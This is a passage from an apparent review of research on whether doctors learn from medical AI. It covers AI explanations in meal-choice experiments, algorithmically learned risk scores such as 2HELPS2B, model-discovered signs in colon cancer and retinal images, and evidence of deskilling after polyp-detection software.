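Results from students may not carry over to these doctors. The weakest students gained most from HipGuide, which suggests that a specialist would gain less. But a specialist knows more about the disease and may be quicker to see what is new in an explanation. For example, a radiologist who has read thousands of scans could learn from a single unfamiliar sign, while a student is still learning to find the spot.

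### A year of supervised use

Li and colleagues point out that AI courses for radiologists usually measure how confident or satisfied people feel afterwards, and that few include an objective test. The longest study of students who use AI during their clinical training also lacks an objective test. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed 372 fourth- and fifth-year medical students in China for 12 months as they used AI systems on hospital wards, supervised by senior doctors. At the start, after six months and after a year, the students filled in questionnaires about how much they took part in AI-assisted diagnosis, how well they understood AI and how they thought critically about medical problems.

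All three scores rose during the year. Average critical thinking went from 4.23 to 4.78, but students would expect to improve over a year on the wards anyway, and the study had no group without AI. The researchers therefore compared students with each other and found that those who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis at the start tended to report better critical thinking a year later, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. The link was modest. A student one standard deviation above average in participation would score about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in critical thinking.

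Yang and colleagues think that using AI teaches students how it works and where it fails, and that this understanding, which they call AI literacy, makes them more critical. They report that AI literacy accounts for 38% of the link between participation and critical thinking, but their published numbers are inconsistent. They give the indirect effect as 0.142, which is 60% of the total link of 0.237, while multiplying the two steps (0.341 and 0.289) gives about 0.10.

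A more basic weakness is that nobody tested the students' diagnoses. A student who becomes more confident may rate her critical thinking more highly without diagnosing any better. In Teng and colleagues' trial, AI explanations raised students' confidence whether or not they were correct. More conscientious students may also use the AI more and become better thinkers for reasons unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues accept both points and call for experiments with objective measures of performance.

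Supervision may still matter. In an editorial on the two studies, Ong and colleagues suggest it as one reason why supervised students reported benefits while Teng and colleagues' students, who worked alone, gained nothing from correct explanations. This fits the lung-scan experiment, where a lecturer went through the annotations. But all the students in the year-long study were supervised, so we can't tell from it what difference supervision made. Teng and colleagues tested how well students answered questions with the explanations in front of them, and did not test what they remembered later.

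The link was strongest among students who had used more technology before and said they wanted to master the subject, and weakest among those with little experience and less interest in mastery. If AI does help students learn, it may help most those who would have done well without it. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with hip fractures.

### An explanation that improved decisions but taught nothing

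Anything a doctor learns from a model's reasons while treating a patient is incidental learning, a by-product of another task. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina tested whether people learn this way from an AI's advice. Their participants compared meals, and were unpaid visitors to a research website and paid online workers, not clinicians.

In each question, people saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. The answer depended on one fact about food, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first without help, the second with whatever kind of help the researchers were testing, and the third without help. The second question measured the immediate benefit of the help, and the third measured learning.

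The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right answer, although the researchers told people it was right most of the time. For comparison, each person also answered some questions without any AI. On some of these they learned only whether they were correct, and on others they also read a one-sentence explanation, worded exactly as the AI would have given it.

The researchers reported each improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

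$$c = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

Someone who goes from 50% to 70% has gained 20 of the 50 points available, so *c* is 0.4. For people whose scores fell, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead. The table gives the average *c* for each kind of help.

| Experiment | What the AI showed | Immediate benefit | Learning from the AI | Learning from a verdict alone | Learning from a verdict and explanation |
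|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2 (268 people) | Answer and explanation, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3 (221 people) | Explanation without an answer | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The first experiment showed people a recommendation and its reasons together, as diagnostic software usually does. People made better choices with this help, but when the same fact came up later, they did no better than people who had only seen "Correct" or "Not quite". The difference between 0.21 and 0.19 could easily be chance.

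People did learn from the same explanation when they answered first and were then told whether they were right. When the AI gave them the answer immediately, they could choose correctly without thinking about avocados. Gajos and Mamykina conclude that the recommendation made it unnecessary to think through the explanation, though they measured only learning, not how carefully people read.

### Answering first, or getting no answer

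Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn more if they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the second experiment, people answered first, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and could then change their answers. Many did, and their final answers were better than their first ones, but they learned no more than people who had received only a verdict.

This is surprising because people who read the same explanation after being told whether they were right also answered first, and they did learn. One difference is that people who saw "Not quite" knew they were wrong, while people who got advice from a system that is "right most of the time" could not be sure. People who can explain away a disagreement have less reason to revise their beliefs. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may have treated the AI's advice as optional extra information, or trusted it less than an explanation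 they thought came from human experts. The experiment does not show which of these mattered.

If doctors behave like the people judging meals, following the advice to record a diagnosis before they see the model's will not teach them much.

In the third experiment, the AI gave an explanation but no answer. People read, for example, that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and had to work out which meal to choose. Their choices improved, and this time they also learned. They did about as well on the later question as people who had received a verdict and an explanation. The researchers repeated the experiment with new people and found the same pattern, though the paper gives the size of this second group as both 270 and 300.

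No single experiment included both showing and withholding the answer, so the comparison between them is indirect. The mix of people also differed, with paid workers making up 34 of the 251 people in the first experiment and 185 of the 221 in the third. But the repeat used only unpaid volunteers and its findings matched those of the third experiment, so recruitment probably does not explain the result.

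Research on navigation has found a similar result. Gajos and Mamykina describe a study by Dey and colleagues that showed people their position on a map, with or without arrows telling them where to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but the people without arrows learned more about the area. They had enough information from the map to choose each turn, but had to make the choice themselves.

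Gajos and Mamykina asked people how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI withheld its answer and people had to work it out themselves, those who scored high learned significantly more than those who scored low (0.39 compared with 0.26). With the two kinds of feedback that did not involve AI, there was no clear difference between the two groups. A system that makes people work for the answer could therefore widen the gap between people who enjoy mental effort and people who don't.

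### Less reliance without more learning

Gajos and Mamykina report that, in earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, people were less likely to rely too much on an AI if they had to wait before submitting a decision, give their own answer first, or ask for the advice before it appeared. Some overreliance remained. Buçinca and colleagues thought that answering first helped because it made people engage with the AI's information.

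The second meal experiment casts doubt on that explanation, because people who engaged with the information should have remembered some of it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may instead make people think harder about what they already know, and so stick to their own judgement more often. A doctor could get better at resisting a model's mistakes in this way without learning anything from its reasons. A design may therefore achieve appropriate reliance without a tutor effect, or the reverse.

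The form of the explanation may also matter. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one answer over a particular alternative, called the foil. Suppose a doctor suspects that a breathless patient has pneumonia and the model suggests heart failure. An ordinary explanation might list the signs of heart failure, such as swollen ankles and an enlarged heart. A contrastive one would focus on the signs that point to heart failure rather than pneumonia in this patient, such as fluid on both sides of her chest and no fever, so it would directly address the doctor's mistake, if there is one.

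When there are only two meals to choose from, the software can explain its choice by comparing it with the other meal. A patient may have any of a dozen diseases, so the software needs the doctor's own diagnosis, or a prediction of it, to make a similar comparison. The custom GPT-4 system in Everett and colleagues' trial could make this comparison when the doctor answered first, but the trial did not test whether doctors learned from seeing the two sets of diagnoses compared.

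Some evidence suggests that contrasts are persuasive. Gajos and Mamykina cite a study in which more people chose the healthier of two meals when the explanation explicitly compared them than when it gave the same facts without a comparison. But people made that choice with the explanation on the screen, so the result doesn't show whether they learned from it. In Gajos and Mamykina's own experiments, every explanation was contrastive, yet people learned nothing from some of them, so a good contrast is evidently not enough if the answer comes with it.

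### From meals to patients

Gajos and Mamykina's experiment on avocados was very different from hospital work, and its AI never made a mistake. They therefore did not test what happens when an AI gives a misleading explanation without giving a diagnosis. A doctor who works through such an explanation carefully may reach the wrong diagnosis and remember the false reason afterwards. They also tested only immediate learning, in a session that typically took six minutes, and they point out that experts making important decisions may think more deeply about advice than their participants did.

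The explanations also had an advantage over most explanations in medical software, because each stated a general fact. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" also helps with the next meal. A heat map or a list of factors describes one patient, so the reader has to work out the general rule herself. A written explanation can state the rule, but that helps only if the rule is true.

Withholding the answer would also be harder to justify with a real patient. In the meal experiments, the explanation almost revealed the answer, so people lost little by not seeing the answer itself. But a lung spot may have a worrying ragged edge and a reassuringly small size, and a doctor shown only these observations still has to weigh them. If the model weighs them better than she does, hiding its recommendation could harm the current patient for the sake of later ones.

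Teaching on old cases avoids this conflict. The correct diagnosis is already known, so a doctor can give her own answer, find out whether it was right and then read the reasons. This is the arrangement people learned from in all three meal experiments. It requires accurate explanations, but they don't have to come from an AI. A model could still make it practical by writing explanations for far more cases than a lecturer has time to cover, as long as somebody checks them.

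Such teaching doesn't have to hide the model's answer completely. The students with the annotated lung scans saw the AI's probability of cancer throughout their training and still learned something, perhaps because they were there to learn and a lecturer explained what they saw. Gajos and Mamykina mention a similar result in chess, where people learned from an AI's recommended moves when the explanations included carefully chosen chess knowledge. Chess players are usually thinking hard already, but incidental learning would have to work for doctors who may not be, such as those at the end of a long list of scans.

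## Can doctors take over a checklist or a sign that a model found?

Researchers can take a scorecard or a visible sign from a model, check it on other patients and teach it to doctors, who then treat patients without the computer. A scorecard is a short list of factors with points that a doctor adds up by hand. A visible sign might be a pattern of cells that a complex model was using and doctors had never learned to look for.

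### How an algorithm writes a scorecard

Doctors used scorecards long before machine learning. CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age over 75 and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. Experts usually wrote such scores by hand or fitted a statistical model and rounded its weights, according to *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017).

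Rounding can distort a score. Suppose a model gives four factors the weights 1.4, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45, which round to 1, 1, 0 and 0. A patient with only the last two factors now gets no points, even though their combined weight was 0.9. A patient with only the second factor gets a full point for a weight of 0.6.

RiskSLIM, the method in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), avoids this by searching for whole-number points from the start. In outline, the algorithm looks for the points that make the following sum as small as possible:

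$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\beta_0+\beta^{\top}x_i)}\right)\;+\;C\,\lVert\beta\rVert_0$$

*N* is the number of past patients, and *x*ᵢ records which factors patient *i* had. *y*ᵢ is 1 if the patient had the disease and −1 if not. *β* holds the points for each factor, which are whole numbers, and *β*₀ is a starting value shared by all patients. The first part of the sum measures error, and it grows when the model gives a low risk to a patient who had the disease or a high risk to one who did not. In the second part, ‖*β*‖₀ is the number of factors on the card, and *C* is the penalty for each one.

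A higher *C* gives a shorter card. If *C* is 0.01, another factor goes on the card only if it improves the fit by more than 0.01. A factor that improves the fit by 0.004 stays off, even though it would have made the predictions slightly better.

*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes an earlier version, SLIM, which has the same structure but counts wrong answers in the first part. A SLIM card therefore gives each patient a yes or no rather than the risk that a RiskSLIM card gives.

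With 24 candidate factors and points from −10 to 10, there are more than eight trillion possible cards with exactly six factors. The software avoids trying them all by proving that whole groups of cards are worse than the best one found so far.

### A score for hidden seizures

Severely ill patients can have seizures without visible twitching. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect these seizures, but monitoring every patient for days takes a lot of equipment and staff. Struck and colleagues used RiskSLIM to estimate which patients are at risk of them. Rudin, who advocates models that are readable from the start, was a co-author.

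The researchers had 5,427 recordings from three American hospitals, and 719 of them (13%) included a seizure. They gave the algorithm 24 candidate factors and allowed at most six on the card. The algorithm produced a score called 2HELPS2B, whose name is a mnemonic for its contents.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be short seizures | 2 |
| Periodic discharges on one side of the brain or independently on both, or slow rhythmic waves on one side | 1 |
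| An earlier seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |

A later study, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a patient whose arm had recently been twitching and whose first hour of EEG showed periodic discharges on one side. She gets one point for each, so her score is 2 and her predicted risk of a seizure is 27%. If the discharges came faster than twice a second, she would score 3 and her risk would be 50%. A brief rhythmic burst as well would raise her score to 5 and her risk to 88%.

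The published risks fit a simple formula, in which *s* is the score:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-s}}$$

Each point therefore multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7, whichever factor it comes from. The card lists the risk beside each score, so the doctor doesn't need the formula.

The algorithm discovered no new signs. The researchers had chosen the candidates partly because earlier studies had linked them to seizures. The card shows how the risk changes when several signs appear together, which the researchers had not known. It also shows what to leave out. For example, bleeding in the brain adds no points, because 12% of patients with it had seizures, about the same as everyone else.

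### What the short card costs, and whether it travels

Struck and colleagues measured accuracy with the same ranking score as in the experiment with anaesthetists, where 1 is perfect. The short 2HELPS2B card scored 0.819, compared with 0.837 for a model with 21 factors and unrounded weights. A conventional model limited to a few factors with small whole-number weights ranked patients about as well as 2HELPS2B (0.821), but its predicted risks were off by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 2HELPS2B.

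The 2020 study tested the card on 2,111 other patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium. The card's accuracy fell slightly, to 0.804, and the average error in its predicted risks rose to 4.0 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of a seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
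| Actual, original hospitals | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Actual, later study | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The card performed well, but in both studies it underestimated the risk for a score of 2. A hospital could correct this by changing 27% to 34% in the list of risks, without changing any points. A similar correction would be much harder to make in a neural network.

The researchers also used the first hour of EEG to work out how long to monitor each patient. About 40% of patients scored 0, and 3.1% of that group went on to have a seizure within three days, so the researchers consider one hour enough for patients who score 0. They recommend 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more. A common recommendation had been to monitor every patient in a coma for 48 hours. Coma did not predict seizures in either study of the card, though an earlier analysis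 by the same group had found that it did.

All of these patients had at least 12 hours of EEG, so a doctor had already thought them worth monitoring, and they were not typical of everyone who might have a hidden seizure. The one-hour rule could perform differently if a hospital began to screen many more people. The researchers also treated any finding missing from the records as absent.

Doctors can look the card up in an online calculator, QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, and researchers elsewhere have studied it. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine recordings from an intensive care unit in Taiwan. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examined whether it also predicts who regains consciousness and who dies in hospital. The calculator and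 these studies are evidence of interest in the card, but not of how many hospitals use it to decide whom to monitor. The 2020 study left the card's effects on costs, seizure detection and patients' recovery to later research.

All of these results are about the card. Neither of Struck and colleagues' studies compared neurologists' estimates of a patient's risk before and after they learned it, so neither measured a tutor effect. A doctor who has memorised the six factors can use them without a computer, since the arithmetic is trivial. But she still has to recognise a periodic discharge on an EEG, and the card doesn't teach that. The people who entered data for the original study had to pass an exam on EEG patterns first.

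### Checklists with only ticks

A checklist is simpler still, because every item counts the same. Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, developed a way to learn one from patients' records. Ghassemi, the critic of explanations for individual patients, is a co-author. The result is a rule of this form:

$$\text{predict the disease if}\quad x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \;\ge\; M$$

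Each *x* is 1 if the answer to an item is yes and 0 if it is no, and *M* is the number of ticks needed. The algorithm can also turn a measurement into a question, such as whether blood lactate is above a certain level, and set that level. A hospital can add conditions, including fairness between groups of patients. For example, it might require that the checklist miss no more cases among women than among men.

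A checklist loses accuracy mainly because it gives every finding the same weight. Of the patients with brief rhythmic bursts, 69% had a seizure, compared with 23% of those with an earlier seizure. 2HELPS2B gives the bursts an extra point, but a checklist would have to count each finding as one tick. A checklist also gives only a yes or no, so a doctor could not tell a patient at 12% risk from one at 3% if both fell below the threshold.

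Zhang and colleagues report that simple checklists can perform well, but how much accuracy they lose depends on the disease. A checklist that counts every item equally loses little if several factors matter about equally, but fits poorly if one strong factor dominates. To help a hospital judge this, the method reports an optimality gap, which is the difference between the error rate of the best checklist found so far and the lowest error rate any checklist could have. Suppose the best checklist so far is wrong for 15% of patients, and the software has proved that no checklist can be wrong for fewer than 14%. Further searching is then hardly worthwhile, and if 14% is too many, the hospital needs more items or a different kind of model.

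### Looking at the skin around a lesion

Scorecards use factors that people have already named, but image models work from pixels. If an image model finds a useful sign, someone has to work out what the sign is before anyone can teach it to doctors.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues studied a model that diagnosed skin lesions. Heat maps indicated that the model used the skin around a lesion as well as the lesion itself, so the researchers taught students to look there too. According to Medical Xpress' *Study illustrates huge potential of human, artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine* (2020), people learned to use such pointers to improve their own diagnoses without AI.

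A doctor who saw one of these heat maps during a clinic might have taken the colour outside the lesion for a mistake, like colour on a rib in a lung scan. Somebody has to compare many maps to see that a model regularly uses the area outside the lesion, and for which diseases.

The researchers couldn't tell from the maps alone whether the model was responding to sun damage, which is medically relevant, or to a ruler in the photograph, so they had to supply the medical interpretation themselves. Students then improved at diagnosing without the model, which is some evidence that the interpretation was useful, since learning about a meaningless detail should not have helped them.

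### A pattern of cells in colon cancer

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) documents these steps more fully for colon cancer: train a model to predict how patients will fare without telling it what to look for, find out which features it relies on, and check whether one of them predicts survival when people look for it themselves.

The model in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* gave each patient a risk score based on images of tumour tissue. The researchers then used a second model to group small patches of tissue that looked alike. Together, these groups accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores. In the group most strongly linked to high risk, clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells lay next to fat. The researchers named this the tumour adipose feature, and people could pick it out with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

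In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether pathologists could use the sign in ordinary work. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience of such tissue, studied and discussed example patches from the original research. They looked at the sign at several magnifications, then practised on archived cases to agree on how to score it. Between December 2021 and February 2022, they used an ordinary microscope to examine glass slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. They did not know the patients' outcomes.

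Each pathologist scored the sign as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They chose the same category in 72% of cases, and in 90% they agreed on whether the sign was widespread. Kappa for this second judgement was 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and is 1 when two people always agree. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for judging whether a tumour has invaded small vessels, a sign that pathologists already use routinely.

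The sign did predict survival. According to the figures behind the survival curves, 25 of the 63 patients with a widespread sign (40%) died within two years, compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with a widespread sign died at 1.87 times the rate of the others (interval 1.23 to 2.85). The link remained after further adjustment for age, sex and several features of the tumour.

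Patients with the sign in one or a few places died at about the same rate as patients without it (0.91 and 1.00 times that rate). A pathologist therefore has to judge how far the sign extends, not just notice it.

The two pathologists learned the sign and kept using it over about three months of scoring. They made no survival predictions before or after the training, so the study does not show how much better they became at predicting survival. Both also co-wrote the paper, worked together to align their scoring, and jointly settled their disagreements before anyone compared the scores with survival. Pathologists who learned from a short course might agree less often.

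### Did pathologists need the model?

Pathologists found almost the same sign without the model and reported it in the same year. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes their sign. In colon cancer, it is present when at least five tumour cells touch fat cells with no other tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compares the pathologists' sign with the model's, and several of its co-authors had worked on the model's version. A later meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports that the two signs overlap substantially.

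This weakens the claim that only a model could have found the sign, but it makes the sign more credible. A model can learn a quirk of one laboratory's slides, but pathologists using microscopes in another hospital are unlikely to find the same quirk. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes a separate model that predicted whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. That model also singled out fat, in this case inflamed fat containing a few tumour cells.

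Nobody yet knows why the fat sign is linked to survival. The researchers who built the survival model suggest that fat cells may help the tumour, that the sign may reflect obesity, or that it may simply mark a tumour with a ragged, invasive edge. All the studies in the meta-analysis were retrospective, and differences in the patients' treatment may have affected their survival. Like the blood culture order, the sign may predict a poor outcome without causing it.

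### Reading a patient's sex from the eye

A pathologist who scores a new sign well may have partly known it already. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, avoided this problem by using a task that eye doctors cannot do. Image models can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists can't, and they have no clinical reason to try, so any skill they show at the end of the experiment must be new.

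Delavari and colleagues trained a model on photographs of healthy eyes and studied its heat maps. They also used a technique that alters a photograph until the model classifies it as male or female as strongly as possible. The "male" versions had thicker, more prominent blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches, and tested each one by measuring new photographs with software.

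Nine of the 14 differences appeared in a first set of 100 photographs. Only five of those nine appeared again in a second set of 400, and the differences were much smaller. Men's vessels had an average of 379 branches and women's had 329 in the first set, compared with 351 and 335 in the second, where the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Vessels seemed to cover a clearly larger share of the whole retina in men in the first set, but the share was the same in both sexes in the second. If the researchers had stopped after studying the heat maps, nine of the 14 differences they taught might have been wrong or too weak to confirm.

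They then taught 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, each ophthalmologist looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a man's eye and a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. The lesson took about 15 minutes and consisted of a presentation on the differences, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each. Afterwards the ophthalmologists judged 100 pairs again, without feedback or help from the model.

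| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of such images | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists started at the 50% expected from guessing and ended up right about two times in three. That gain of 14 points is large for a quarter of an hour of teaching. They had done better during practice, so either they had already lost some of that skill by the final test or the practice pairs were easier.

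The experiment had no group that practised with feedback but heard nothing about vessels or the optic disc. People can learn to sort pictures from feedback alone, so the experiment does not show how much the model's discoveries contributed. Unlike the small experiment with hip fractures, it also had no later test, so it's unknown whether the ophthalmologists could still sort the pictures a week afterwards.

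Delavari and colleagues suggest that people learned everything their model could use to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Comparing people's scores with the model's is reasonable, because the model's ranking score (0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another) equals the share of pairs, each with one man's and one woman's photograph, that it would get right. But their model was weak and was trained on about 3,300 photographs. The best earlier model in their comparison, trained on nearly 1.8 million, scored 0.97. Doctors have therefore not yet learned most of what a retina shows about a patient's sex.

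### Who checks that the sign is real?

Clinicians propose the factors for a scorecard, and the algorithm only chooses among them and sets the points. The card is the complete model, so testing it on new patients tests exactly what the doctor will use. Doctors learn a sign from an image model through a person's description of it, which can be wrong even if the model is right. The researchers who studied lymph nodes caution that one of their groups of patches may contain several different patterns, in which case no precise definition would fit them all.

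If separate teams independently describe a sign that a model found in the same way, the description is less likely to be one person's guess. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, a study of scans of an eye disease that damages central vision, two teams of retinal specialists separately looked at ten images from each group a model had formed. Each team listed up to three features that most of the images shared.

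Even when there is agreement on a sign's name, researchers still have to test whether the sign predicts anything by measuring it in patients whose data weren't used to discover it. The colon cancer study did this most convincingly. Pathologists scored the sign themselves at a hospital in a different country from the original data, and their scores predicted survival. Delavari and colleagues also used new patients, but their photographs came from a Vancouver hospital that had also supplied part of the model's training data.

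Models that predict sex from retinal photographs do not always work as well on photographs from other places. The model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* was right for 86.5% of photographs from the collection it was trained on, but 78.6% of those from an outside hospital. At that hospital, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes and only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Delavari and colleagues left out diseased eyes, so their ophthalmologists might also be worse at identifying sex in the patients they usually see.

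### Why a lesson differs from an explanation at work

In these studies, doctors learned a general rule that someone had already chosen and usually tested. A doctor who works out a rule from heat maps during a clinic has to test it herself, on patients whose outcomes she may never hear about. The students who trained on annotated lung scans were in a position closer to that of the ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study, because the students had a lecturer and no patients waiting.

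The lesson also leaves out the model's answer, which seemed to get in the way of learning in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments with meals. The ophthalmologists had to make their own choice for every practice pair before they saw the correct one. The correct choice came from the patient's record, so it was right even where the model would have been wrong.

Selecting a few rules in advance has drawbacks. A model may combine hundreds of faint patterns, but a lesson can include only those that people can name and see. A mistake in the lesson would also reach everyone who took it, so a false sign in a textbook could affect thousands of decisions, not just one as a single misleading explanation does. Doctors would then have no model output on the screen to check the sign against.

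A sign may be easy to teach once it has been identified. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with Biederman and Shiffrar's research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that was thought to take years to master. After the researchers identified the feature that mattered and explained it, beginners quickly did as well as professionals. Similarly, despite their years of looking at retinas, the ophthalmologists did no better than people who had never seen one, either before the lesson or after it.

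## Does regular use of a model wear skill away?

A doctor who works with a model every day may stop practising the part of the job that the model does and get worse at it, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always had the model may never acquire the skill, which is called never-skilling. Mis-skilling means that a trainee picks up the model's errors and repeats them in her own work. Most of the evidence from hospitals concerns deskilling and comes from colonoscopy.

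### Three months with a polyp detector

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a growth. The software gives no reasons, so studies of it provide no direct evidence about explanations, but they do show what can happen to a skill when a model regularly does part of the work.

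Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

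The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, because doctors were still getting used to it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
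|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. A commentary published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

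Doctors with a high detection rate prevent more cancers, so the fall could matter to patients. But doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. They may have missed mainly small growths, although advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a more serious loss.

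### What else changed that winter?

A detection rate does not measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer of their patients have them. In Poland, other things also changed between the two periods, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 after. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests that busier doctors may have paid less attention to each procedure. But Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. A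 change in the kind of patient is at least as plausible an explanation as a heavier workload.

Patients seen after the software arrived were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. But the adjustment could use only what the centres recorded, and they had no record of why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

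The fall also varied between centres. Detection without the software, calculated from the published counts, fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another, but only from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the centres with the lowest rates had less room to get worse. They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why detection fell most at the best centres, but not why the average fell, unless the centres as a group had happened to do unusually well that autumn.

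The results from days with the software on are a further reason for doubt. The detection rate on those days was also lower than before the software arrived, though that difference could have been chance. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the gap between days with and without the software should have been wide. It was about 3 points, compared with an average of 8 in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Both rates would be lower, as they were here, if fewer patients had adenomas or if doctors searched less carefully every day. The gap is also too uncertain (roughly −1.5 to 7.5 points) to rule out many explanations.

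Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same three rates. A trial that compares days with and without software may exaggerate the software's benefit, because the doctors may already be doing worse without it than they used to. In Poland, the software appeared to raise the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors had found them in 28.4% of patients before they had the software.

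### Loss of skill or loss of effort?

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on a machine may be less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. In another experiment, on breast X-rays, readers found fewer cancers when they expected the computer to help. A doctor who has only stopped searching the edges of the screen could start again when reminded, without having to relearn a lost skill.

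According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk, one of the study's lead researchers, said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without the software or examined patients differently. The team also did not check whether the fall was reversible.

In one of several letters the journal published in response, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". By this they mean that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, such as checking that the camera has covered the whole bowel. They consider this dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills its doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The study did not measure how thoroughly the doctors inspected the bowel, so it cannot show whether they had improved at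 anything else.

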